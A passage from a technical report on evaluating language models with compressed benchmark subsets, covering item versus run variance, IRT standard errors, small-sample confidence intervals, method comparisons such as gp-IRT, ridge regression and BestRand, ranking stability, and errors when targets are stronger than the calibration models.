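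Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. Item variance was 74% of the total for the median model. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

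Suppose the 74% share applies to a model with a true score of 70%, and the budget is 500 answers. Running 100 items five times gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and even infinitely many runs of those items would only reduce it to 4.0. Running 500 items once gives about 2.0 points. If new items are free, as when the full benchmark already exists, the evaluator should use the budget for new items before repeating any.

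Counting the 500 answers as 500 independent pieces of evidence is also a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval based on all 495 of a model's runs on 99 problems was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as needed for describing performance on those 99 problems alone, where the choice of items adds no uncertainty. A compressed subset is used to estimate results on items the model has not answered, so its interval should include item variance. When the intervals included it, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

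When two similar models are compared on the same items, much of the item variance cancels. Wang found that run variance is usually the larger part in these paired comparisons, which makes repeated runs worthwhile. One experiment compared two training runs that started from the same saved model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The standard error due to item variance was about a sixth of that due to run variance. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding questions, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the evaluator ignores the pairing, and by 8 points with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowers this to between two and four points.

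These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who mainly studied single scores and used a temperature of 0.3 for most models. Wang's finding holds best between 0.7 and 1. In Wang's paired comparisons on the coding benchmark CRUXEval, item variance dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run variance dominated at 0.8, while total variance was similar. An evaluator would have to repeat some runs at the temperature in use to learn which variance is larger.

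Agents vary more between runs than these programming results suggest. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that the share of variance due to differences between items on GAIA ranged from 30% to 77% across models. At 30%, repeating each item without limit would narrow the interval for a single score by about 45%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 agent runs, reports measurable variation even at temperature zero, caused by the software that runs the model and by the agent's environment. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these early differences grew into different strategies.

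Scores also vary between checkpoints saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters on the science questions of ARC Challenge, and the scores spanned 1.7 points. Testing one checkpoint repeatedly would not reveal this variation.

### Why IRT standard errors can be too small

The standard error of an IRT ability estimate assumes that a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed, which psychometricians call *local independence*. The random-subset formula does not need this assumption. Local independence fails if, for example, a model is better at contract law than its overall ability suggests. Its answers to ten contract law questions will then all tend to be better than expected, so the tenth will add less information about its overall ability than the first.

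A short calculation shows how much this matters. Define the *residual* of an answer as the mark minus the probability that the IRT model predicted. The ability estimate is the value at which the residuals, weighted by discrimination, add up to zero. Take n items that each carry information I:

1. If the residuals are independent, the variance of their weighted sum is nI.
2. If each pair of residuals has a correlation r, the variance is nI × (1 + (n − 1)r).
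3. Dividing by (nI)² gives the variance of the ability estimate, and the inverse of that variance is the information the test really provides.

The result is

effective information = nI / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of I/r. With r = 0.01, 100 items are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are equivalent to 91, and no number of items is equivalent to more than 100. If an evaluator stops a test after 100 items because the reported standard error has reached 0.3, the actual standard error is about 0.42.

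Survey statisticians use the same correction for people sampled in groups. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to language models that judge the same answer repeatedly, and finds that ten ratings carry as much information as between one and two independent ones. Test items are much less alike than repeated ratings, so a benchmark subset should lose far less information this way.

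The problem is well documented in human testing for questions that share a reading passage. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* reviews evidence that standard IRT overstates the precision of ability estimates from such tests and biases estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Errors in discrimination are a particular concern for adaptive tests and methods such as metabench. These select items by Fisher information, which depends on the square of discrimination, so the errors also affect which items are selected.

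Evidence is mixed on whether the items in AI benchmarks are independent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds that widely used benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, which makes the effective number of independent items smaller than the number of prompts. But *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. It reports average residual correlations of 0.004 for HellaSwag and 0.002 for GSM8K, and only about 1% of HellaSwag's item pairs exceeded 0.20, a common warning level.

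Yet even a small average correlation can matter when there are many items. If 0.004 were the right value of r, the reported standard error would be about 15% too small for 100 items and less than half the correct size for 1,000. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes equally informative items with equal correlations, and average correlations this close to zero are hard to estimate. Still, the calculation suggests dependence is a modest problem for an ordinary subset of 100 items. The problem is more serious for long tests and for subsets whose selection method happens to favour items of one kind.

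### Intervals for small tests

Evaluators commonly report a 95% interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The 95% interval based on the theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times to estimate their variability, failed similarly.

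The problem is greatest for scores near 0% and 100%. The standard error is calculated from the observed score instead of the true one, so a model that passes every item gets an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the *Wilson interval*, which uses the standard error implied by each possible true score, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After s right and f wrong answers, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The table compares the intervals for a test of 100 items.

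| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.0–78.8% | 60.4–78.1% |
| 97 | 93.7–100.3% | 91.5–99.0% | 91.5–99.4% | 91.6–98.9% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% | 96.4–100% |

The choice between the normal approximation and the Wilson interval hardly matters when a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. At 97 correct, the normal approximation includes impossible scores above 100% and leaves out some plausible low ones. It is also unreliable near 0%, which matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a small test, the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

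The intervals above all assume independent results, so related items need a different method. In simulations where groups of questions shared a difficulty level, Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for the grouping were too small on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. The comparison favoured this model because it matched the one used to simulate the data. When the researchers tried true accuracies that did not match its starting assumptions, its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

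These intervals apply to the share of right answers on a random subset. An evaluator cannot use them unchanged for a cluster-weighted mean, a p-IRT estimate or a regression estimate, because the errors of those methods also depend on how closely the target model resembles the calibration models. The evaluator cannot determine that resemblance from the number of questions the target gets right and wrong on the subset.

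## Tests on models like those used for calibration

Public leaderboards let researchers test a compression method without running any new models. They take a table of many models' answers to every item, hide some of the models, and calibrate the method on the rest. They then use only the hidden models' answers on the subset to estimate their full scores, and compare these estimates with the true scores. Hidden models chosen at random will resemble the calibration models in strength and in the mistakes they make, so the experiment measures how well the method interpolates. Hiding the strongest models is a much harder test, which the next section covers.

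### The original claims

Maia Polo and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks in this way. Most of their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They collected the answers of 395 models to about 29,000 items in six datasets, including MMLU. They then calibrated on 75% of the models and estimated the scores of the rest. They ran similar experiments on HELM Lite, a shorter version of HELM, with 30 models, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges the responses of 100 models to 805 prompts.

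With 100 items per dataset, the best methods had an average error of about two points on every benchmark. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 items per dataset were enough, for a total of 180 instead of 29,000.

Errors on individual models were also fairly small. Among 99 hidden models, the gp-IRT estimate of the MMLU score was within four points for every model except one, which had an extremely low score. The errors were slightly smaller for stronger models. However, Maia Polo and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which may hide larger errors on single runs.

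The tests also included 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. These models tend to be unusually good at some MMLU subjects and relatively poor at others. Subsets chosen by clustering the calibration models' answers became clearly less accurate on these models, while subsets chosen by clustering IRT parameters were only slightly affected.

About 330 random MMLU items would be as accurate as the 100 selected ones, so most of the reduction from 14,000 items comes from MMLU's size rather than from item selection. Getting from 330 items to 100 took about four million calibration answers, from 296 models that each answered all of MMLU. Leaderboards supply these answers for free, but an evaluator with a new or private benchmark would have to pay for them.

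### Eleven methods under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks: 18 that test language models, and ImageNet, a set of 50,000 pictures for image recognition. Each benchmark had results from 83 to 448 models. The researchers calibrated on a random 75% of the models, allowed each method 50 items per target model, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They later ran it with 100 and 200 items.

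The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks. Two of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. One fills in the target's missing answers by principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns in the table of answers. The other uses gradient descent to optimise the choice of items and their regression weights together.

| Method | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
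|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain mean | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Random items, principal components | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Anchor Point Predictor | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
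| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The first row is close to what sampling theory predicts (5.2 points for 50 items at a true score of 70%).

At 50 items, the estimation formula matters more than the choice of items. Replacing the plain mean with ridge regression on the same random items reduces the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points. Choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets then reduces it only to 2.7. The weighted mean of anchor points is no better than random sampling, which is consistent with how Vivek and colleagues intended it to be used, only for ranking.

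The simple regression, whose strong performance Zhang and colleagues emphasise, loses its lead as the number of items grows. Both IRT methods match it at 100 items, and p-IRT has the lowest error at 200. The Anchor Point Predictor gets worse between 100 and 200 items. It performs worst when the subset is large and the full benchmark is small, and several of these benchmarks are very small. One has only 277 items, so a subset of 200 is most of the test.

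Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many items beats every method, but their averages don't quite support this. The plain mean of 100 random items has an error of 3.3 points, while three of the methods have errors between 2.7 and 3.0 with only 50. The results are closer with more items, at 2.1 points for 200 random items and 2.0 or 2.1 for the best methods with 100. A good method therefore seems to reduce error about as much as doubling the number of items, and sometimes a little more. An evaluator could run more items instead if that is easier than collecting calibration data.

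These averages include target models that resemble the calibration models to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity as how often two models were both right or both wrong on an item, beyond what would be expected by chance given their scores. They found that almost every method except the plain mean had larger errors on less similar targets. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than the plain mean with 100, but the plain mean was more accurate for the least similar models. A low average error is therefore weaker evidence about an unusual model than about a typical one, even if both score in the same range.

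### How many calibration models a method needs

Most of Zhang and colleagues' methods used at least 60 calibration models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* used 15, 30 or 50 calibration models, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, on many of the same benchmarks. Its subsets contained 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. Even 5% of a large benchmark is a lot of items. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, it is about 600.

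With 30 or 50 calibration models, mRMR item selection with kernel ridge regression had the lowest errors and the highest rank agreement. It beat ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets, so careful selection can help once the estimation formula is good. Much of the improvement still came from the formula. Two older methods, anchor points and gp-IRT, both became more accurate when kernel ridge regression replaced their estimation formulas but their items stayed the same.

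With very few calibration models, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative items. gp-IRT had lower errors but did less well on rankings, because the items it chose and its estimates varied a lot between runs. The paper also found that metabench tended to do poorly with so few models, since it needs many more to fit its item parameters. Kipnis and colleagues had used more than 5,000.

Even within the range of the calibration models, the kernel regression estimates were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Regression commonly has this effect because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Models much better or worse than the calibration models may pass or fail every item, and the paper advises against using its subsets for them.

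These results apply to items marked right or wrong. The paper also tested two document summarisation datasets, where each answer gets a score on a continuous scale. On these datasets, mRMR was not consistently better than picking the best of many random subsets, and ordinary regression did better than the version that also uses pairs of items. In another experiment, on coding problems, the researchers chose items using models' success rates on one attempt, then predicted their success rates when allowed up to 64 attempts. Anchor points combined with a regression did best, particularly with larger subsets. One possible reason is that mRMR tends to select items of medium difficulty, and an item that is moderately hard with one attempt may be easy with 64.

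Ling and colleagues went further and gave every method only five calibration models. They compared BestRand with random sampling and several other methods on 70 benchmarks. These were the average errors on the 44 text benchmarks when the subset contained 10% of the items:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.7 |
| ZipBench | 3.0 |
| Random items, plain mean | 3.2 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 |
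| Anchor points, weighted mean | 6.8 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 11.7 |
| SparseEval, linear | 22.3 |

ZipBench is an IRT method for use with few calibration models, which it supplements with artificial ones. SparseEval repeatedly swaps items in and out of the subset to improve a regression or neural network that predicts the full score. Five data points are far too few to train either predictor, and an error of 22 points makes the estimate useless.

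This experiment seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that gp-IRT is much more accurate than random sampling. The most likely explanation is the number of calibration models. Ling and colleagues also ran tests with up to 1,000 calibration models on 12 text benchmarks. The methods that learn from model answers improved as the number of calibration models increased, and the best of them became about as accurate as BestRand.

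Across all 70 benchmarks and six subset sizes, BestRand's average error was 16% lower than that of random sampling, ZipBench and gp-IRT taken together. BestRand was also half as likely as these methods to produce a particularly large error. Ling and colleagues ran random sampling and BestRand 10,000 times each but the other methods only three times, so the other methods' estimates are noisier. The pattern was similar in a check on six benchmarks with ten runs per setting.

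Some methods need no calibration models because they choose items by their wording, for example by picking questions that differ as much as possible from one another. Ling and colleagues tested four such methods on six benchmarks and found that the methods often had much larger errors than a random draw.

A target model can also come from a different family than the calibration models, even if it is no stronger. When Ling and colleagues calibrated and tested on separate model families, using 20% of the items, the average error was 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for random sampling and 2.2 for gp-IRT. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* also excluded whole families from calibration, and found that its method still generally outperformed the alternatives, but by a smaller margin. An unfamiliar family therefore reduces the benefit of calibration, but neither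 experiment shows a collapse.

### Agent benchmarks

Ling and colleagues' comparison included ten agent benchmarks, in which models use tools, operate a computer or work at a command line. The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, of subsets that keep the same share of items.

| Share of items kept | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Agent, random | Agent, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
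| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Agent benchmarks look much harder to compress, but this is mostly because they are smaller. A tenth of MMLU is 1,400 items. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has 89 items in total, so a tenth of it is nine. For a random subset containing 10% of N items, the standard error formula simplifies to

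SE = 3 × √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1))

For a true score of 70% (or 30%, which gives the same result), the expected average error is 11.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 points on BFCL, a test of tool use with 5,106 items. The same calculation, using each benchmark's size, gives an average of 5.8 points across all ten agent benchmarks and 3.9 across the 44 text benchmarks. Ling and colleagues measured 5.5 and 3.2, so size alone explains most of the gap between the two groups.

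An evaluator should therefore consider the number of items to keep rather than the percentage. A random subset of Terminal-Bench would need about 70 of the 89 tasks to bring the expected error down to two points. That saves little, even though each task is expensive. Calibration data might help, but few models have complete results on costly agent benchmarks, and gp-IRT with five calibration models was slightly worse than random sampling here (6.0 points at 10%).

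The true error is probably larger than the table shows. Ling and colleagues treated each model's recorded scores as fixed, so their figures leave out the variation between an agent's runs, and averaging over nine tasks would reduce that variation only a little.

Ling and colleagues also tested models that control a car in a simulator. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes, they removed 65% of the routes and estimated each model's success rate from the rest. The average error was 3.4 points with random selection and 2.6 with BestRand. When they chose routes to match four measures at once, including driving smoothness, the success-rate error stayed at 2.6 points and the errors on some other measures fell. One subset can thus serve several measures if the evaluator considers them when choosing it.

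### Choosing items for their discrimination

Methods that choose items by Fisher information rely on estimates of discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested how much these estimates help. It used MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered the questions.

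The researchers divided Global MMLU by language and subject area into 42 small tests of about 67 items each. For each test, they fitted the IRT models on 80% of the language models and kept the half of the items with the most information at average ability. They checked whether this half ranked the other 20% of the language models in the same order as the full test. The table shows the median Spearman correlations. The last row uses an IRT model with a third item parameter, the chance that even a very weak language model will guess the right answer.

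| Basis for choosing items | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 0.96 | about 0.7 |
| Difficulty only (Rasch model) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.95 | 0.69 |

On MGSM, the choice of method hardly matters, and subsets that use discrimination are no better than random ones. On Global MMLU, subsets that use discrimination still beat random ones but do worse than those that use difficulty alone, and the most elaborate model has no advantage over random selection.

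The Rasch model's perfect median of 1.00 calls for some caution. It means that the 20 or so hidden models kept essentially the same order in at least half of the 42 tests, even though half of the items were missing. That is surprisingly good, since random halves reach only about 0.7. The decline from row to row, which is evidence about the added parameters, is more credible than the size of the gap between the Rasch model and random choice.

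Dhar and colleagues also found that an item's discrimination depends heavily on language. Items that were relatively difficult in one language tended to be difficult in the others, but an item's discrimination in one language only weakly predicted its discrimination in another. Within a language, fitting each half of the models separately gave similar parameters, so estimation noise is not the main cause. When they chose Global MMLU items in one language and used them to rank hidden models in another, the median correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch model and 0.78 with a model that includes discrimination. A subset that works in English may therefore need a separate check before an evaluator uses it in Swahili, the language that differed most from the rest.

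Rank agreement doesn't reveal another problem with choosing items in this way. The most informative items for average models are those of medium difficulty, so the percentage of right answers on them can be a biased estimate of the full score. Suppose that a benchmark consists of 30% easy items, 30% medium ones and 40% hard ones, and that two models have these chances of passing:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full benchmark | Medium items only |
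|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 30% | 64.5% | 80% |
| Weak | 70% | 30% | 5% | 32% | 30% |

A subset of only medium items overstates the strong model's score by 15.5 points and understates the weak model's by 2 points. Adding more medium items would not reduce either error. The subset also exaggerates the difference between the models, which makes it good for ranking them. To recover the full scores, the evaluator has to convert the subset results with a regression or an IRT model, and the quality of the calibration data limits the accuracy of that conversion.

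### How stable the rankings are

Compression usually preserves rankings better than scores. Perlitz and colleagues found that their stratified sampling, which Maia Polo and colleagues adopted, preserves much of HELM's ability to rank models. In Ling and colleagues' comparison, rankings from random subsets with 10% of the items had an average Spearman correlation with the full ranking of 0.90 on text benchmarks and 0.84 on agent benchmarks. With 20% of the items, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.91.

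BestRand barely changed these correlations. On text benchmarks at 10%, it reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.903 to 0.904. This is what we would expect if BestRand mainly removes the common shift, which doesn't affect the order.

Subsets with about the same number of items can produce very different rank agreement. Ling and colleagues' data include GPQA, a set of 546 difficult science questions, and IFEval, a 541-item test of following instructions. Random subsets with 10% of the items had an average correlation of 0.57 on GPQA and 0.97 on IFEval. The spread of the models' scores may explain much of this difference. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* that 470 leaderboard models all scored between 21% and 45% on GPQA. Many of them were barely better than guessing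 among four options, which leaves little real difference for a subset to detect.

#### Why a high correlation can hide close comparisons

A rank correlation counts easy comparisons along with difficult ones. Suppose that ten models have these scores on the full benchmark:

30%, 31%, 40%, 41%, 50%, 51%, 60%, 61%, 70%, 71%

They form 45 pairs. In five of these the models are one point apart, and in the other 40 they are at least nine points apart. Now suppose a subset gets all 40 distant pairs right and all five close pairs wrong. The Kendall coefficient is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78. Every model is out of place by exactly one rank, so the Spearman coefficient is

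1 − 6 × 10/(10 × 99) = 0.94

A paper could accurately report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 for a subset that got every close comparison wrong. If the subset ordered the close pairs at random, the correlation would average 0.97.

The error formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of how often a random subset will order two models correctly. The table assumes that both models score around 70%, the correlation between their marks is 0.5, and the full benchmark has 14,000 items.

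| Items in subset | 1 point apart | 2 points apart | 5 points apart | 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | 59% | 71% | 86% |
| 100 | 59% | 67% | 86% | 99% |
| 250 | 64% | 76% | 96% | over 99% |
| 500 | 69% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |

A hundred items thus identify the better of two models very reliably when their scores are ten points apart, but only slightly more often than a coin toss would when they are one point apart.

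#### The smallest difference a subset can detect

Yauney and colleagues measured this directly. They grouped pairs of models by the difference between their full scores and counted how often a subset ranked the two models in each pair correctly. They then looked for the smallest difference at which the subset was right at least 80% of the time, a threshold conventionally used in planning statistical experiments. Their data came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks). They used up to 300 calibration models and repeated each experiment 50 times.

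With ten items, no method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or four points apart on BIG-Bench Hard. When two models were two points apart on MMLU-Pro, the best method ordered them correctly at most 65% of the time. With 500 items, many methods, including random sampling, were right more than 90% of the time. This is better than the 84% in the table above, perhaps because the answers of models with similar scores have a correlation higher than 0.5.

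Careful selection helped most in the smallest subsets. Ten anchor points were enough to order MMLU-Pro models more than four points apart. By the calculation used for the table, ten random items would require a gap of about 12 points. Evaluators often needed as many as 250 items to order fairly similar models, and at that size random sampling was competitive with the other methods.

Anchor points did much better here than in Ling and colleagues' comparison, where their rank agreement was lower than that of random sampling. One study calibrated on 300 models and the other on five. Five models give few distinct patterns of answers, so the clustering algorithm can't distinguish many items that differ for other models.

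Close comparisons are common on real leaderboards. Yauney and colleagues' 470 models scored between 10% and 59% on MMLU-Pro, an average of almost ten models per percentage point. If an evaluator uses 250 random items and the errors follow the same assumptions as in the table, the part of the error that the models don't share has a standard deviation of about two points. A model in the middle of the ranking could easily move four points relative to the others, which is nearly 40 places up or down. The correlation between the estimated and true scores would still be about 0.99, because two points is small compared with the 49-point range of scores.

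A model's rank is more stable when its score is far from those of other models. The top rank is therefore more stable when the leader is well ahead than when it is one of a cluster, and an evaluator can't tell which is the case from the overall correlation. For a particular decision, the most useful figure is the chance of ordering two models correctly given the gap between their scores.

Developers often choose between models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only instruction-tuned models with eight billion parameters. With subsets of 25 MMLU-Pro items, 51% of the pairs of models were too close for the subset to rank reliably.

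## Tests on models stronger than those used for calibration

When a developer has just trained its strongest model, there may be no equally strong models to calibrate a compressed test on. Researchers simulate this situation with old leaderboard data by calibrating on weak models and estimating the scores of strong ones.

### Results when only weak models are available

Zhang and colleagues ranked the models on each of their 19 benchmarks by their scores on the full benchmark. They calibrated on the lowest 50%, estimated the scores of the top 30%, and left out the models in between. They used the same 11 methods as in their interpolation experiment and again repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

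| Method | Interpolation, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 100 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Random items, plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
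| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Point Predictor | 3.6 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Random items, principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 |

Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 subsets, the best method under interpolation, did worse than the plain mean on all 19 benchmarks. Going from 50 items to 200 more than halves the error of the plain mean, but the error of ridge regression on random items falls only from 13.6 points to 11.1. Most of that error therefore comes from the formula, not from which items were drawn. The IRT methods do much better than ridge regression, but they too are further behind the plain mean, in relative terms, at 200 items than at 50.

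The same formula can be accurate for one model and badly wrong for another. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ImageNet models with less than 80% accuracy, ridge regression still beat the plain mean for target models in that range, but its estimates became much worse for models above 80%.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* reports a similar experiment on seven benchmarks, with 30 calibration models and 10% of the items. The calibration models came from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%, and the targets were again the top 30%.

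| Method | Error, interpolation | Error, bottom 70% | Error, bottom 50% | Kendall, interpolation | Kendall, bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Random items, plain mean | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 1.9 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
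| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The paper's own method (last row) has the lowest error under interpolation but about the highest when the targets are stronger than the calibration models. It also puts about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order, up from 8%, while the plain mean gets about 12% wrong in both cases. Even when the bottom 70% of models are used for calibration, so that the weakest targets score just above the strongest calibration models, the method's error is five times as large as under interpolation.

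An unfamiliar model family reduces accuracy far less than a stronger model does. In the paper's tests on families excluded from calibration, the mRMR method's error stayed at 1.5 points, so the larger errors seem to come mainly from the target model's strength rather than its novelty. A new frontier model may be both stronger and from an unfamiliar family, and none of the paper's experiments isolates that combination.

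Ling and colleagues tested several kinds of shift with five calibration models and 20% of the items. In the test closest to frontier evaluation, they calibrated on models from the lowest 75% and estimated the scores of the top 25%. They also tested the reverse and, separately, calibrated only on models older than every target.

| Method | Weak to strong | Strong to weak | Older to newer |
|---|---|---|---|
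| BestRand | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Random items, plain mean | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| ZipBench | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| gp-IRT | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

All the errors are small because 20% of a benchmark is usually hundreds of items, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of their errors. BestRand, which uses other models only to choose among random subsets, kept its advantage. Every method that fits a formula or clusters to past results did worse than random sampling. The two SparseEval methods had errors of 16 and 22 points in the weak-to-strong test, but they did nearly as badly without any shift, so those errors are not evidence about extrapolation.

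### Why regression underestimates strong models

Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's items are ordinary and 40% are hard, and that every calibration model fails all the hard ones. The models' full scores then depend only on the ordinary items. A regression fitted to them multiplies the share of ordinary items passed by 0.6 and gives the hard items no weight. If a new model passes 90% of the ordinary items and half of the hard ones, its true score is 74%, but the regression estimates 54%, however many items it uses. It cannot estimate more than 60% for any model. The plain mean of a random subset has no such limit and averages 74% over repeated draws.

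When calibration models pass hard items on multiple-choice tests, they often do so by guessing. Lucky guesses are unrelated to a model's other answers, so the regression gives those items little weight. A strong model passes the same items through ability, but its passes get the same low weight. Ridge regression adds to the problem because its penalty on large weights pulls estimates towards the calibration models' average.

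This explanation implies that regression will usually underestimate strong models, which is the dangerous direction when a developer is checking a capability threshold. Zhang and colleagues report only absolute errors, which do not show the direction of the error. The plots in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* show underestimates for the strongest models even under interpolation.

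That paper also reports the root mean square error for extrapolation, which gives extra weight to large errors. If errors are normally distributed around zero, it is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. For the mRMR method, the ratio was 1.26 under interpolation (1.93 against 1.54 points), but only 1.08 with calibration models from the bottom half (11.36 against 10.54). The errors were therefore similar in size for most models, as we would expect if nearly all of them were underestimates. An underestimate of 10.5 points would make a model with a true score of 65% appear to score about 54%.

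The ranking also deteriorated, so adding ten points to every estimate would not fix this. Strong models that pass nearly every selected item receive nearly the same estimate, however much they differ on the rest of the benchmark.

The direction is less clear for the other methods. The ratio was 1.29 for anchor points, which does not indicate a consistent direction, and 1.17 for gp-IRT, which is compatible with a partial bias.

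### Similarity and strength

Almost all of Zhang and colleagues' methods, apart from the plain mean, had larger errors on targets less similar to the calibration models. For a target with score p and a calibration model with score q, they define

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They then average this over the calibration models. Observed agreement is the share of items that both models pass or both fail. Expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the share they would agree on if their answers were unrelated.

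A large difference in strength limits the measured similarity between two models. Suppose the calibration model scores 50% and the target scores 80%, and the target passes everything the weaker model passes. They agree on 70% of the items and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, so their similarity is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the target scored 95%, the highest possible similarity would be 0.1. A model can therefore count as dissimilar just because it is much stronger, even if the same items are relatively easy or hard for both.

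Scores near 0% and 100% are easier to estimate, so Zhang and colleagues divided each error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's score. For ridge regression on random items, the correlation between these adjusted errors and similarity was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

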